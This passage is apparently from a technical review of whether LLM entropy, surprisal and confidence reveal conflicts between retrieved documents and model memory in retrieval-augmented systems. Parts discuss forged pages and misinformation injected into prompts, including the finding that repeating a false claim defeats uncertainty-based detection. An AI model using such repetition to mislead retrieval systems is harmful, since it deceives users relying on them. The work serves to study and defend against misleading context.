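In the president example, H₀ is 0.29 bits and H_c is 0.99, so the confidence gain is −0.71 and CK-PLUG flags the position. The weight α is 0.99 ÷ 1.28, or 0.78. CK-PLUG then gives Biden 83% and Trump 17%, whereas COIECD gave Trump 97%. Both methods detected the same disagreement but resolved it in opposite directions. COIECD is right if the page is up to date and CK-PLUG is right if someone forged it, but neither entropy value distinguishes the two cases.

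An appendix replaces the test CG < 0 with a stricter one for each model, CG < ε × H_c, with ε between −1 and −3. No token could meet these thresholds as printed, because H₀ would have to be negative. The experiments clearly did change tokens, so the code must differ from the formula.

With α set by hand, the method strongly affects which answer Llama 3 8B gives when passages contain swapped answers. Among responses that contained either the remembered answer or the passage's, the remembered answer's share was 43.5% with ordinary decoding, 9.9% at α = 0 and 71.9% at α = 1. The entropy test is important for keeping the text intact. At α = 0, 82.4% of responses contained one of the two answers when the method changed only the tokens this test flagged, compared with 53.8% when it changed every token.

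This comparison shows that leaving most tokens unchanged helps, but it does not show that the flagged tokens are the ones in conflict. Changing an equal number of randomly chosen tokens would have been a more informative control.

The automatic version improved on ordinary retrieval in 20 of 24 combinations of model and task. The largest gain was 6.4 points, for Llama 2 7B on fact-checking, and many of the other gains were a point or two on samples of 1,000 questions. Because the automatic version only moves answers towards memory, the gains suggest that memory was often the better source when a retrieved passage raised entropy. Such passages may have been poor or irrelevant rather than contradictory.

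### False statements inserted into the prompt

Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, measured how uncertainty changes when a prompt contains a falsehood. They asked four models 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and kept the 43% to 79% that each model answered correctly. They then put either a false sentence or an unrelated one before each question. For "Who directed 2001: A Space Odyssey?", the false sentence named Alfred Hitchcock as the director, and an unrelated one was about the invention of video recorders. In further runs, they repeated the false sentence two, five or ten times.

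The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Question only | Unrelated sentence | One false sentence | False sentence ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 95.8% | 92.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2% | 91.4% | 78.1% | 57.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 86.6% | 51.6% | 26.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 82.9% | 73.4% | 35.9% | 15.8% |

A second version of the prompt asked for an answer that was "true" as well as exact. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy after ten repetitions to 81.0%, but made little difference to Mistral and Llama.

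Fastowski and Kasneci recorded three uncertainty scores for each answer: entropy over the ten most probable tokens, the average probability of the output tokens, and perplexity, the inverse of length-normalised probability. When a model kept its correct answer, these scores barely changed, even if a false sentence in the prompt conflicted with that answer. Average token probability stayed between 0.92 and 0.97 whether the prompt contained the question alone or added a false or unrelated sentence, and it varied by at most 0.02 within any one model.

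According to Fastowski and Kasneci, uncertainty rose by up to 56.6% when a false statement led to a wrong answer. When the statement was repeated, uncertainty in the wrong answers fell on all three scores, to as much as 52.8% below its level on prompts without the false statement. The two-answer model from the previous section fits this pattern. One false statement may bring the two sources close to balance, where entropy is highest, and nine more copies may then make the false answer much more likely than the correct one.

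The percentages need careful interpretation because the groups contain different questions. Apart from Llama 2, the models gave almost no wrong answers to the unaltered prompts, and those few must come from facts the model could recall only some of the time. Adding one false sentence brings better-known facts into the group of wrong answers, and adding ten brings in still more. Part of the change in uncertainty could therefore reflect which questions were in each group. Tracking each question across prompts would avoid this problem and would also show how well the entropy shift works as a detector.

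Unrelated sentences generally produced the highest uncertainty, especially among wrong answers, although they lowered accuracy by only 3 to 13 points. A detector that looks for rising entropy could therefore react more strongly to an unrelated sentence than to a false one. Fastowski and Kasneci conclude that uncertainty might reveal a single false statement but isn't suitable for detecting deliberate manipulation, since an attacker can repeat the claim.

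These experiments, like those on COIECD and CK-PLUG, used models from 2024 or earlier. Jeripity Venkata tested newer models but recorded no token probabilities, so his results don't show whether repetition affects those models' entropy in the same way.

### Surprisal of the words in the context

These measurements all come from the model's answer, but uncertainty can also be measured earlier, while the model reads the document. A language model computes a distribution over the next token at every position in its prompt, and these distributions give the surprisal of each word in a retrieved page. If the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "Biden" and 0.05 to "Trump" after the words "The president is", then "Biden" has a surprisal of 0.07 bits and "Trump" has 4.3 bits. This method requires no second prompt and identifies the exact word that might be in conflict.

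In *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) tested whether surprisal can identify contradictions between pairs of sentences. For example, "John is in the kitchen" contradicts "John is in the bedroom", so "kitchen" should have high surprisal when the bedroom sentence comes first. They placed each pair in a template, averaged the surprisal of the words in the second sentence, and labelled the pair a contradiction if the average exceeded a threshold.

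Shi and colleagues first had to turn token probabilities into word probabilities. The probability of the token "John" also covers words that begin with it, such as "Johnathan", so it overstates how likely the word "John" is. They added an explicit option for the word to end after each token, which separates "John" from the longer words.

The reported correlation between surprisal and contradiction is positive across several datasets and model families. The method also beat a weak baseline that used only sentence length, but it clearly failed on negation. After a premise that put John in one room, the model didn't assign higher surprisal to a statement that he was "not in the" same room. Its surprisal seemed to depend more on which words usually occur together than on what the sentences meant.

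Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, found a related weakness using short Dutch stories from experiments on human readers. In one of them, Megan eats one piece of fruit but not another, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The story makes sense only if the first fruit was an apple. The researchers varied both fruits and measured how surprising the model found the final one. The table uses this story to stand for all 36 in the set and ranks the four versions by their average surprisal:

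| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | Surprisal of the final fruit, "apple" |
|---|---|---|
| an apple | an apple | lowest |
| an apple | a pear | second lowest |
| a pear | an apple | second highest |
| a pear | a pear | highest |

The last two stories are equally incoherent, because Megan hasn't eaten an apple in either. But surprisal is much lower in the third than in the fourth, just because the word "apple" has already appeared in a sentence saying she didn't eat one. All ten models showed the same order. Human readers make a similar mistake, which psychologists call a coherence illusion. Surprisal from GEITje, a Dutch model with 7 billion parameters, also predicted how long people looked at the words.

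A false answer should therefore become less surprising each time a document mentions it, even if the first mention is a denial. The score is also likely to miss a contradiction if the wrong name already appears in the question. Measuring only the first mention would help with repetition within a document, but not with a name already in the question.

Both studies concern contradictions between parts of the prompt. Using the same score for conflicts with the model's memory again risks mistaking ignorance for conflict. If a model spreads its probability evenly over twenty names, the name in the document has a surprisal of 4.3 bits, the same as "Trump" in the president example, even though the document doesn't contradict anything in the model's memory.

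Comparing the surprisal of the document's name with that of the model's most likely name would separate the two cases. In the president example, "Trump" is 4.2 bits more surprising than "Biden", while the difference is zero if twenty names are equally likely. Shi and colleagues define a version of surprisal relative to the most likely word, but they used ordinary surprisal in their main experiments. Subtracting the closed-book entropy from the surprisal of the document's name would also separate the cases, giving 4.0 bits for the president example and zero for the twenty names. This is close to COIECD's original quantity, except that the surprisal comes from the model's predictions before it has read the name.

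Many factors besides factual disagreement would affect even a relative score. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compared several kinds of faulty sentences and found higher surprisal for sentences that were odd in meaning than for ungrammatical ones. It also lists word frequency, ambiguity and idiom as influences on surprisal. *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026) analyzed 70,000 mentions of people, places and things in 16 genres of English. Those most central to a text had significantly higher surprisal than the rest, even after controlling for position and length. The answer to a user's question is often central to a retrieved page, so it could have high surprisal even if the page is correct and consistent with the model's knowledge.

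### Entropy shifts without a conflict

A context can confirm a model's knowledge, fill a gap in it, or distract or confuse the model, and each of these effects changes entropy. The cases below use invented probabilities, and all but the second assume only two possible answers.

| Effect of the context | Entropy before | Entropy after | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms a known answer (0.95 → 0.99) | 0.29 bits | 0.08 bits | no |
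| Supplies an unknown answer (twenty equal names → one at 0.95) | 4.32 bits | 0.50 bits | no |
| Distracts from a known answer (0.95 → 0.80) | 0.29 bits | 0.72 bits | no |
| Contradicts a known answer with equal strength (0.95 → 0.50) | 0.29 bits | 1.00 bit | yes |
| Overrides a weaker belief (0.70 → 0.02) | 0.88 bits | 0.14 bits | yes |

Entropy falls in two cases without a conflict and one with a conflict, and it rises in one case of each kind. A high threshold could separate the equal contradiction from the distraction in this table, but it would still miss the override, in which the model assigns almost no probability to its original answer.

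Poorly written contexts are a particular problem for the evidence on CK-PLUG, which compares intact supporting passages with conflicting passages whose answers were replaced. One example in *Parameters vs. Context* asks what category Hurricane Charley was when it hit Florida. The experimenters' program replaced the correct answer, 4, with 21, apparently wherever the digit occurred, so the passage describes a Category 21 hurricane in the "20021" season with winds of "2210 kmh". If entropy rises on a text like this, the cause may be the garbled numbers rather than the contradiction. A fairer comparison would garble the supporting passages in the same way but keep their answers intact.

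Irrelevant passages are common in real retrieval, and they appear to remove most of COIECD's advantage. In the main experiments, every passage contained the answer. Yuan, Yang and colleagues also tested passages from an actual search system, on questions that the model had answered wrongly from memory. COIECD had an exact-match score of 16.84%, against 16.80% for ordinary decoding. When they filtered out the unhelpful passages, COIECD scored 35.8% and ordinary decoding 34.9%.

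A method called CRUX treats a fall in entropy as good news. Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025), in *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, designed it to predict whether an answer is correct. They sample ten answers with the context and ten without it, and compute the semantic entropy of each set. The entropy reduction is

ΔH = H(answers without context) − H(answers with context)

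They interpret a large reduction in entropy as a sign that the model has used the context. A reduction near zero may mean either that the model already knew the answer or that it failed to understand the passage. To tell these apart, they measure how similar all twenty answers are to one another. They then train a small neural network to combine this similarity with the entropy reduction into a confidence score.

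On five question sets, the AUROC for identifying correct answers ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.75 to 0.91 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Entropy reduction contributed less than these figures suggest. For Llama, entropy reduction without the similarity measure did worse on every dataset, sometimes only slightly, than the best of six existing methods based only on how much a model's answers agree.

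The test also made falling entropy look like a sign of useful evidence, because Yuan, Zhang and Kao kept only questions that the passage could answer. A model that followed the passage was therefore usually right. With a false passage, the same drop in entropy would mean more confidence in a wrong answer. In the last row of the table above, entropy falls by 0.74 bits because the model has adopted the document's answer, which may be right or wrong.

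The similarity measure might detect some of these cases. Suppose all ten closed-book answers are "Biden" and all ten answers with the page are "Trump". Both entropies are zero, so the entropy reduction is also zero, but 100 of the 190 possible pairs of answers don't match. The similarity measure would give the same result if the page had corrected a mistake.

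## High confidence in answers taken from a wrong context

Models are often almost as confident in an answer taken from a false document as in one taken from a true document. *When Evidence Conflicts* measured this on HealthContradict, a set of yes/no health questions, each paired with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it.

### Correct and incorrect documents

The researchers ran all 920 instances through six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4, three Qwen models, and Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama adapted to medicine. The models answered without writing any reasoning first. The researchers took the logits of "YES" and "NO" at the answer position, applied a softmax to those two alone, and used the larger probability as the confidence, which therefore can't fall below 0.5. The table gives averages over the six models. AUROC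 here is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.665 | 0.151 |
| Correct only | 0.916 | 0.813 | 0.057 |
| Incorrect only | 0.425 | 0.477 | 0.456 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.084 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 0.714 | 0.654 | 0.168 |

According to Zhang and colleagues, who built the dataset, the correct answer is "no" in 73.5% of instances, so a program that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 0.735. The models beat this baseline by only nine points without documents, and they fall far below it when given an incorrect document.

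ECE is eight times as high with the incorrect document as with the correct one, almost entirely because accuracy was 0.491 lower while average confidence was only 0.054 lower. The confidence difference follows from two other measurements in the paper. Adding the incorrect document after the correct one lowered average confidence by 0.048, and adding the correct document before the incorrect one raised it by 0.006. Both changes produce the same prompt, so the two figures add up to the difference between the documents on their own. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, confidence differed by 0.012 while accuracy fell from 0.949 to 0.411.

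Zhang and colleagues had already found that Llama 3.1 8B's confidence was concentrated near 1 in every condition, while Meditron3-8B's rose with a correct document and fell with an incorrect one. Asked whether cell phones can cause cancer, both models answered "no" from memory, Meditron with a probability of 0.74 and Llama with 0.72. With the incorrect document, Meditron still answered "no", but its probability fell to 0.59, while Llama switched to "yes" with a probability of 0.87. Over the whole dataset, an incorrect document made Llama switch away from a correct answer in 58.7% of cases and Meditron in 31.9%.

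In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Meditron's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only about as well as chance when the documents were incorrect (AUROC 0.487). Its confidence dropped by 0.080 on average, more than twice as much as Llama's, but it dropped for right and wrong answers alike. A user who saw many of its answers might notice that something was wrong with the documents, but couldn't use the model's confidence to tell which answers to reject.

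### Why abstaining by confidence fails

A system can protect its users by answering only when its confidence is high, provided that wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than correct ones (an AUROC above 0.5). With only an incorrect document in the prompt, AUROC was below 0.5 for four of the six models and lowest for Llama, at 0.420. For these four models, withholding the least confident answers tends to remove correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

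The researchers set confidence thresholds intended to let the models answer 75%, 50% or 25% of the questions, and tested them on a held-out fifth of the instances. Compared with answering everything, average accuracy fell by 1.2, 0.9 and 2.1 percentage points, respectively. The thresholds hardly worked for Qwen3-4B because so many of its confidences were practically equal to 1. It still answered 78% of the questions when the target was 25%.

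The two-answer model from earlier, in which the log-odds of the document's answer are a − b, suggests how AUROC can fall below 0.5. With an incorrect document, the language model is wrong when the document's influence (a) exceeds the prior (b), and right otherwise. Its confidence depends only on the size of the difference. If the difference is usually large when the document's influence is greater and small when the prior is greater, the wrong answers will have the higher confidence.

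Trusting the least confident answers instead would help very little when the document is wrong, because 0.477 is so close to chance. When the document is correct, this reversed rule would lower the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.187. To choose between the two rules, the system would first have to determine whether the document is correct, which is what it needs the score for.

### Adding a contradiction can make a model more certain

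Adding a document that contradicts the first does not always make a model less certain, which suggests that token probabilities do not reflect contradiction as such. Adding the correct document before the incorrect one made four of the six models more certain, with lower entropy and a larger logit margin between the two answers. The largest change was in Qwen3-8B, where the margin grew by 3.9 on average, enough to multiply the odds of the preferred answer by about 50. Adding the incorrect document to a context that held only the correct one reduced the margin in all six models.

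The difference makes sense if the model's memory is counted as a source. The models' closed-book answers were right 82% of the time, so in most prompts with only an incorrect document, the document already conflicted with what the model had learned. Adding a correct document introduces another contradiction, but it also supports the learned answer, so two of the three sources then agree. Suppose the model's prior favors the right answer by 2 in log-odds, and the incorrect document favors the wrong one by 3. The wrong answer then has log-odds of 1 and a probability of 0.73, and the entropy is 0.84 bits. Adding a correct document that favors the right answer by 3.5 gives that answer log-odds of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92, and lowers the entropy to 0.39 bits.

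All six models were also more accurate when the correct document came first, by 11.1 points on average. The gap was 19.3 points for Phi-4 and only 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, where it was not statistically significant. Reversing the order changed 18.6% of answers on average. Since each question has only two possible answers, these two averages imply that about 15% of answers were right only when the correct document came first, and about 4% only when it came last.

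Average confidence differed by only 0.011 between the two document orders, so it is almost no help in detecting answers that depend on the order. When asked "Can exercise lower cholesterol?", Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with the correct document first and "no" with the incorrect one first, each time with a probability that rounds to 1.000. The passages quoted from the two documents don't directly contradict each other. According to one, workouts raise "good" HDL cholesterol and lower triglycerides. According to the other, exercise strengthens the heart but doesn't directly lower cholesterol.

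Other tests gave conflicting results about which position has the advantage. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 94.5% with the correct document first and 81.1% with it last, but a small biomedical Llama model did better with it last (57.3% against 51.4%). Meditron3-8B showed no real difference in their test but a gap of 7.2 points in *When Evidence Conflicts*. That study used the models' chat format and ended its prompts with "Answer:". Zhang and colleagues mention neither detail, which may explain the discrepancy. *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (2025) reports that models consistently preferred the most recent statement and repeated ones, and almost always chose a single answer confidently instead of signalling uncertainty. Developers therefore can't rely on a fixed order to give the better document more weight.

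### A classifier trained on confident errors

Since confidence alone failed, the researchers trained a classifier to recognize answers that are wrong despite high confidence. Its inputs were the model's confidence, entropy and logit margin, together with embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) of the question and documents. The training labels marked wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7. The classifier outputs a risk r between 0 and 1, which the researchers combined with the confidence c:

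score = 0.5c − 0.5r

The system then answers only the questions with the highest scores. This table compares the accuracy of the answers it kept under two of the conditions:

| Target share answered | Incorrect only: confidence | Incorrect only: combined score | Incorrect first: confidence | Incorrect first: combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 40.4% | 60.8% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
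| 25% | 39.2% | 72.6% | 79.7% | 94.1% |

The 33-point gain in the bottom row is large, but the test set had only 184 instances, so each model answered about 40 questions there. The comparison is also uneven, because tied confidences led the models to answer 39% of the questions on average under the confidence rule at the 25% target, against 22% under the combined score.

A more serious concern is that the classifier could have learned which questions a model tends to get wrong, without learning anything general about conflict. The classifier takes the question as an input, and many instances share a question, so a random split into training and test sets would put most questions in both. Keeping all instances of a question in the same set would rule out this possibility.

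The classifier also needs labelled errors from the same condition it will be used in. The researchers trained one classifier on prompts with only incorrect documents and another on prompts with the incorrect document first. A deployed system receives a mixture of correct and incorrect documents, with no label showing which condition applies.

To avoid this need for labels, the researchers marked an answer as risky if its confidence was more than 0.3 lower than with the correct document alone, and trained the classifier to predict that drop. This classifier identified errors less well than plain confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.460 against 0.478 for incorrect documents alone and 0.581 against 0.655 for the incorrect document first. Classifiers trained directly on confident errors reached 0.718 and 0.725, respectively. Training on large drops failed because it taught the classifier to find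 answers whose confidence had dropped sharply, while the confidence of a confident error has not dropped much.

### Five rules for uncertainty after retrieval

HealthContradict restricts models to "yes" or "no". *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) examines open-ended questions. It proposes five rules, called axioms, for how uncertainty should change when a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system adds a retrieved passage. The last column of the table shows what happened to the semantic entropy of Llama 2 7B on PopQA. The first four rows use passages from a search system, and the last uses random passages.

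| Answer after reading | Relation to the context | Uncertainty should | Measured semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Context supports it | fall | 3.79 → 3.16 |
| Same as before | Context contradicts it | rise | 4.10 → 3.38 |
| Different | Context supports the new answer and contradicts the old one | fall | 5.09 → 3.01 |
| Different | Context contradicts the new answer and supports the old one | rise | 4.19 → 3.41 |
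| Same as before | Context is irrelevant | stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

The rules assume that the context is factually correct and doesn't contradict itself about the question. If the context were wrong, the third rule would require the wrong behavior. For example, if a forged page leads a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, the context supports the new answer and contradicts the old one, so the rule requires uncertainty to fall.

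Soudani and colleagues tested seven uncertainty scores with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on three question sets. The scores largely satisfied the rules that require uncertainty to fall but largely violated those that require it to rise. The rule about irrelevant contexts held only for some combinations of score, model and question set. Satisfying the rules that require a fall is weak evidence that a score responds to support from the context, because a score that fell whenever the prompt contained a passage would also satisfy them.

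Soudani and colleagues conclude that any context lowers a model's uncertainty, and much of their data fits this. On PopQA, Llama 2's predictive entropy (the average surprisal of ten sampled answers) was 1.29 without a passage, 1.11 with a random passage and 0.34 with a relevant one. On TriviaQA, however, a random passage raised predictive entropy from 1.14 to 1.42 for Llama 2 and from 0.96 to 1.08 for Mistral.

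The fourth rule covers the most dangerous case, in which a model answers correctly on its own but wrongly when given a passage. The rule requires uncertainty to rise in these cases. On PopQA, however, Llama 2's semantic entropy fell from 4.83 to 3.69 with a relevant passage. Predictive entropy also fell, from 1.25 to 0.46, but the drop was not statistically significant. On TriviaQA, predictive entropy rose from 1.03 to 1.40, so uncertainty does not always fall when a correct answer becomes wrong.

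These cases may include wrong answers that agreed with a misleading passage from a search system, as well as wrong answers that contradicted the passage. The main test used the answer key to decide what the context supported, so it counted every wrong answer as contradicting the passage, whatever the passage contained. Soudani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a classifier that compared each answer with the passage itself. Uncertainty again mostly fell when the new answer contradicted the passage. On TriviaQA with the same search system, predictive entropy went from 1.02 to 0.91, a change that was not significant, whereas in the main test it had risen from 0.89 to 1.36.

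They then built a correction from the rules. It multiplies the original uncertainty by a factor that depends on how well the context supports the answer:

corrected uncertainty = (k₄ − α) × uncertainty

α = k₁E + k₂R₁ + k₃R₂

E measures how similar the answers with and without the passage are. R₁ measures how well the passage supports the answer given without it, and R₂ measures how well it supports the answer given with it. In the best version, a model trained to check claims against documents computed R₁ and R₂, and the constants k₁ to k₄ were 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20, so support for the answer given with the passage dominates.

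The correction helped semantic entropy from Llama 2 separate correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. For Mistral, AUROC rose by 0.040 on Natural Questions and 0.016 on PopQA but fell by 0.012 on TriviaQA.

When the passage is false, the same correction would make uncertainty a less reliable sign of error. If the model replaces its right answer with the passage's wrong one, E and R₁ are 0 and R₂ is 1, so α is 0.90 and the correction cuts the uncertainty by 70%. If the model keeps its right answer, E is 1 and both R₁ and R₂ are 0, so α is 0.05 and the uncertainty rises by 15%. The correction therefore helps to detect answers that depart from a good source, but it can't detect answers that repeat a bad one.

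### One question with accurate and misleading contexts

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested the effect of a false context by asking each question with no context, with an accurate context, and with a plausible but false context written by GPT-4.1 mini. The questions came from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. For each prompt, they drew 15 answers from Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Fanar1-9B, a model built mainly for Arabic. They counted a question as mostly correct if more than 60% of the answers were right, and as mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

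This let them follow the same questions from one state to another instead of comparing different sets of questions. They measured uncertainty with EU, the Dirichlet score that treats large logits as evidence. When an accurate context turned mostly wrong answers into mostly correct ones, EU fell, as it should. When a misleading context turned mostly correct answers into mostly wrong ones, EU also shifted lower and varied less, most of all in Gemma. An extended version of the paper, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), adds OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, whose EU stayed relatively stable under misleading contexts. They interpret this as better calibration, but a stable score can't be used to detect that the answers have become wrong.

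Because of the constant-shift problem, a fall in EU does not necessarily mean that the model assigned its answer a higher probability. The researchers also averaged EU over the ten most certain tokens of each answer. Only the prompt with a context included an instruction to cite the source. Tokens copied from a source are usually easy to predict, so the citations alone could have lowered the score.

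Their opening example shows why the differences between logits are useful. The question is who the president of the United States is, and the misleading context names an invented winner of the 2024 election, "Oliver Trump". The table lists the leading logits from Qwen2.5 7B. The last column gives the top token's probability, calculated over only the five tokens printed in the example.

| Context | Top token | Second token | Probability of top token |
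|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Joe", 30.62 | "The", 25.87 | 0.984 |
| Misleading: names Oliver Trump | "Ol", 45.28 | "Oliver", 32.04 | 0.999998 |
| Neutral: asks the model to think about who won | "I", 23.25 | "Don", 21.00 | 0.870 |

Zhou and colleagues interpret the rise from 30.62 to 45.28 as stronger evidence for the false answer. The rise alone wouldn't establish this, but the lead over the second token also grew, from 4.75 to 13.24, so the model did become more confident in this example. These numbers understate its confidence, because "Ol" and "Oliver" are two ways of beginning the same name.

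In a second experiment, they trained simple classifiers on the model's hidden states to predict whether an answer was correct. They compared these classifiers with scores that need no training, using TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and a set of mathematics problems. Averaging their results over the three models and three datasets gives:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.685 |
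| Reliability score from Dirichlet evidence | 0.674 |
| Probability that the model calls its own answer true | 0.642 |
| Classifier on the final token's hidden state | 0.768 |
| Classifier on hidden states averaged over selected tokens | 0.768 |

The classifiers had the advantage of learning from labelled answers. Selecting tokens by their uncertainty, the paper's main proposal, did no better on average than using the final token, even though the researchers reported the best of several selections. The overall pattern had exceptions, such as Gemma on TruthfulQA, where the Dirichlet score had the highest AUROC, 0.790.

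This experiment covered questions that the models answered from memory. It shows that hidden states can predict errors better than output probabilities do, but not that a classifier would catch an answer taken from a false document. The finding about confident errors also appears, without the classifier, in *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts*, a 2025 workshop paper by the same researchers, so that paper isn't independent confirmation.

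### Confidence in what the context says

A model's high confidence in a wrong answer may be justified if its token probabilities reflect how clearly the document it has read gives that answer, since a false document can be perfectly clear. The experimenters, however, scored whether the answer was true.

The prompts lend this some support. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, every prompt with a document instructed the model to answer based on the context. Zhou and colleagues told the model to use only the facts in the sources, and to say it didn't know if they were insufficient. A model that answers "Oliver Trump" under these instructions has followed them. Zhang and colleagues describe the condition with an incorrect document as a test of whether the model follows the instruction to use the context, but they count answers that follow it as errors.

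The questions of whom a page names as president and who actually is president can call for very different probabilities. Suppose a page clearly names Trump, 70% of such pages are reliable, and the probability that Trump is president would be 0.05 if the page were unreliable. A model should then assign a probability near 1 to the page naming Trump, but only 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715 to Trump being president. A clearer page would not close this gap, because the gap comes from doubt about the source.

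We can check how much of the evidence this defence explains for the health questions, because scoring answers against the document instead of the facts just swaps right and wrong. When the models are given only an incorrect document, this rescoring gives an average accuracy of 0.575 and an AUROC of 0.523. Average confidence was probably close to 0.88, the sum of the original accuracy and ECE, and could not have been higher. The models would therefore still be overconfident by up to 0.3, and their confidence would still barely distinguish answers that follow the document from those that don't. Some of the documents are long and unclear, which may explain why the models misread them, but not why they were confident when they did.

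The defence is also weaker against the results of Soudani and colleagues, whose prompt allowed the model to use either the document or its own memory. In some cases, a model given a relevant passage replaced a right answer with one that contradicted the passage. The new answer was then wrong both in fact and according to the passage, yet semantic entropy still fell in those cases on PopQA.

The model's high confidence is easiest to defend in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, where the instructions ruled out any answer from memory. Their results still matter to users of such a system, who usually want to know what is true and see only one confidence score. A fairer test would give the model the same false document under two instructions, one to report the document's answer and one to judge what is true. If confidence in the document's answer fell under the second instruction, that would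 show the probabilities depend on which question was asked. If it stayed near 1, the model would be overconfident about what is true, as well as sure of what the document says.

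## What the difference between two output distributions can decide

Entropy stays the same when a document turns 95% certainty about one answer into 95% certainty about another. Comparing the output distributions with and without the document, token by token, detects the change because it measures how much probability has moved. Some decoding methods use the size of this movement to decide how much weight to give the context. This only makes sense if a larger movement is a reason to trust the context.

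### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The persuasion score of Du and colleagues uses KL divergence, which changes if the two distributions trade places and becomes infinite if one of them rules out a token that the other allows. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, m:

m = (p + q) ÷ 2

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between p and q equals the entropy of their midpoint (the average of the two distributions) minus the average of their entropies. Suppose a model gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without a document, and 0.1 and 0.9 with it. The midpoint is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. It would be the same if the two distributions were swapped. Identical distributions have a divergence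 of 0, and distributions with no token in common have a divergence of 1 bit, or 0.693 nats.

A large divergence can occur without a conflict. If a document moves a model from 95% certainty about A to 95% certainty about B, the divergence is 0.71 bits. If a model spreads its probability evenly over twenty names and a document raises one of them to 95%, the divergence is also 0.71 bits, although the document has only filled a gap. The two values are equal because in both cases the document's answer rises from 5% to 95% and the other answers keep their relative shares. The entropy shift separates the two cases, since it is zero in the first and −3.8 bits in the second.

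### Amplifying the context

Context-aware decoding (CAD), which *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduced, favors tokens that the context has made more likely. It runs the model with and without the context at every step and combines the two probabilities of each token, p_c and p₀:

p_CAD(y) ∝ p_c(y) × [p_c(y) ÷ p₀(y)]^α

The user sets α. A value of 0 gives ordinary decoding, and higher values give more weight to the change. In the two-answer model, the document's answer has log-odds of −b without the document and a − b with it. CAD changes the second figure to:

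log-odds = (1 + α)a − b

At α = 1, CAD counts the document's influence, a, twice, so the document's answer wins whenever a is more than half of b, whereas ordinary decoding requires a to exceed b. If a is positive, CAD can only move the output towards the document.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, found that a fixed α often spoils answers when the context and the model already agree. Their method, also called AdaCAD, sets α separately for each token:

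α = JSD(p₀, p_c)

They reason that models tend to neglect the context in a conflict, so a larger divergence calls for a stronger push towards it. In the earlier president example, the model gives Trump a probability of 5% without the retrieved page and 55% with it. The divergence is 0.17 nats, and AdaCAD raises the 55% to 67%, while CAD with α = 1 raises it to 97%.

Wang and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to compare the methods on two versions of Natural Questions. In one version, a different name replaces the answer in each passage. In the other, the model's own closed-book answer replaces it, so the passage and the model agree. The passage's answer counts as correct in both versions.

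| Decoding | Passage contradicts the model | Passage agrees with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

The largest α in each answer averaged 0.45 for the contradicting passages and 0.28 for the agreeing ones. The divergence is therefore higher when there is a conflict, but it is well above zero without one.

Across four models and six question sets, AdaCAD was on average 2.4 percentage points more accurate than ordinary decoding and 14.2 points more accurate than CAD. These tests were unlikely to penalize a method for favoring the context, because most of the question sets come with a passage known to contain the answer, and the answer key for the name-swapped set matches the altered passage.

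### Prior odds and evidence

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that the divergence can reveal a conflict but can't show which source is right. They start from Bayes' theorem. If the context and the model's memory give different answers, at most one of them is right, and the odds in favor of the context are:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | context right) ÷ P(evidence | memory right)

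The prior odds that the context is right rather than memory depend on where the system runs. If the context is right in 60% of a system's conflicts, memory in 30% and neither in 10%, the prior odds are 2 to 1 for the context. If the divergence exceeds some threshold in half of the conflicts where the context is right and in half of those where memory is right, a value above that threshold leaves the odds at 2 to 1.

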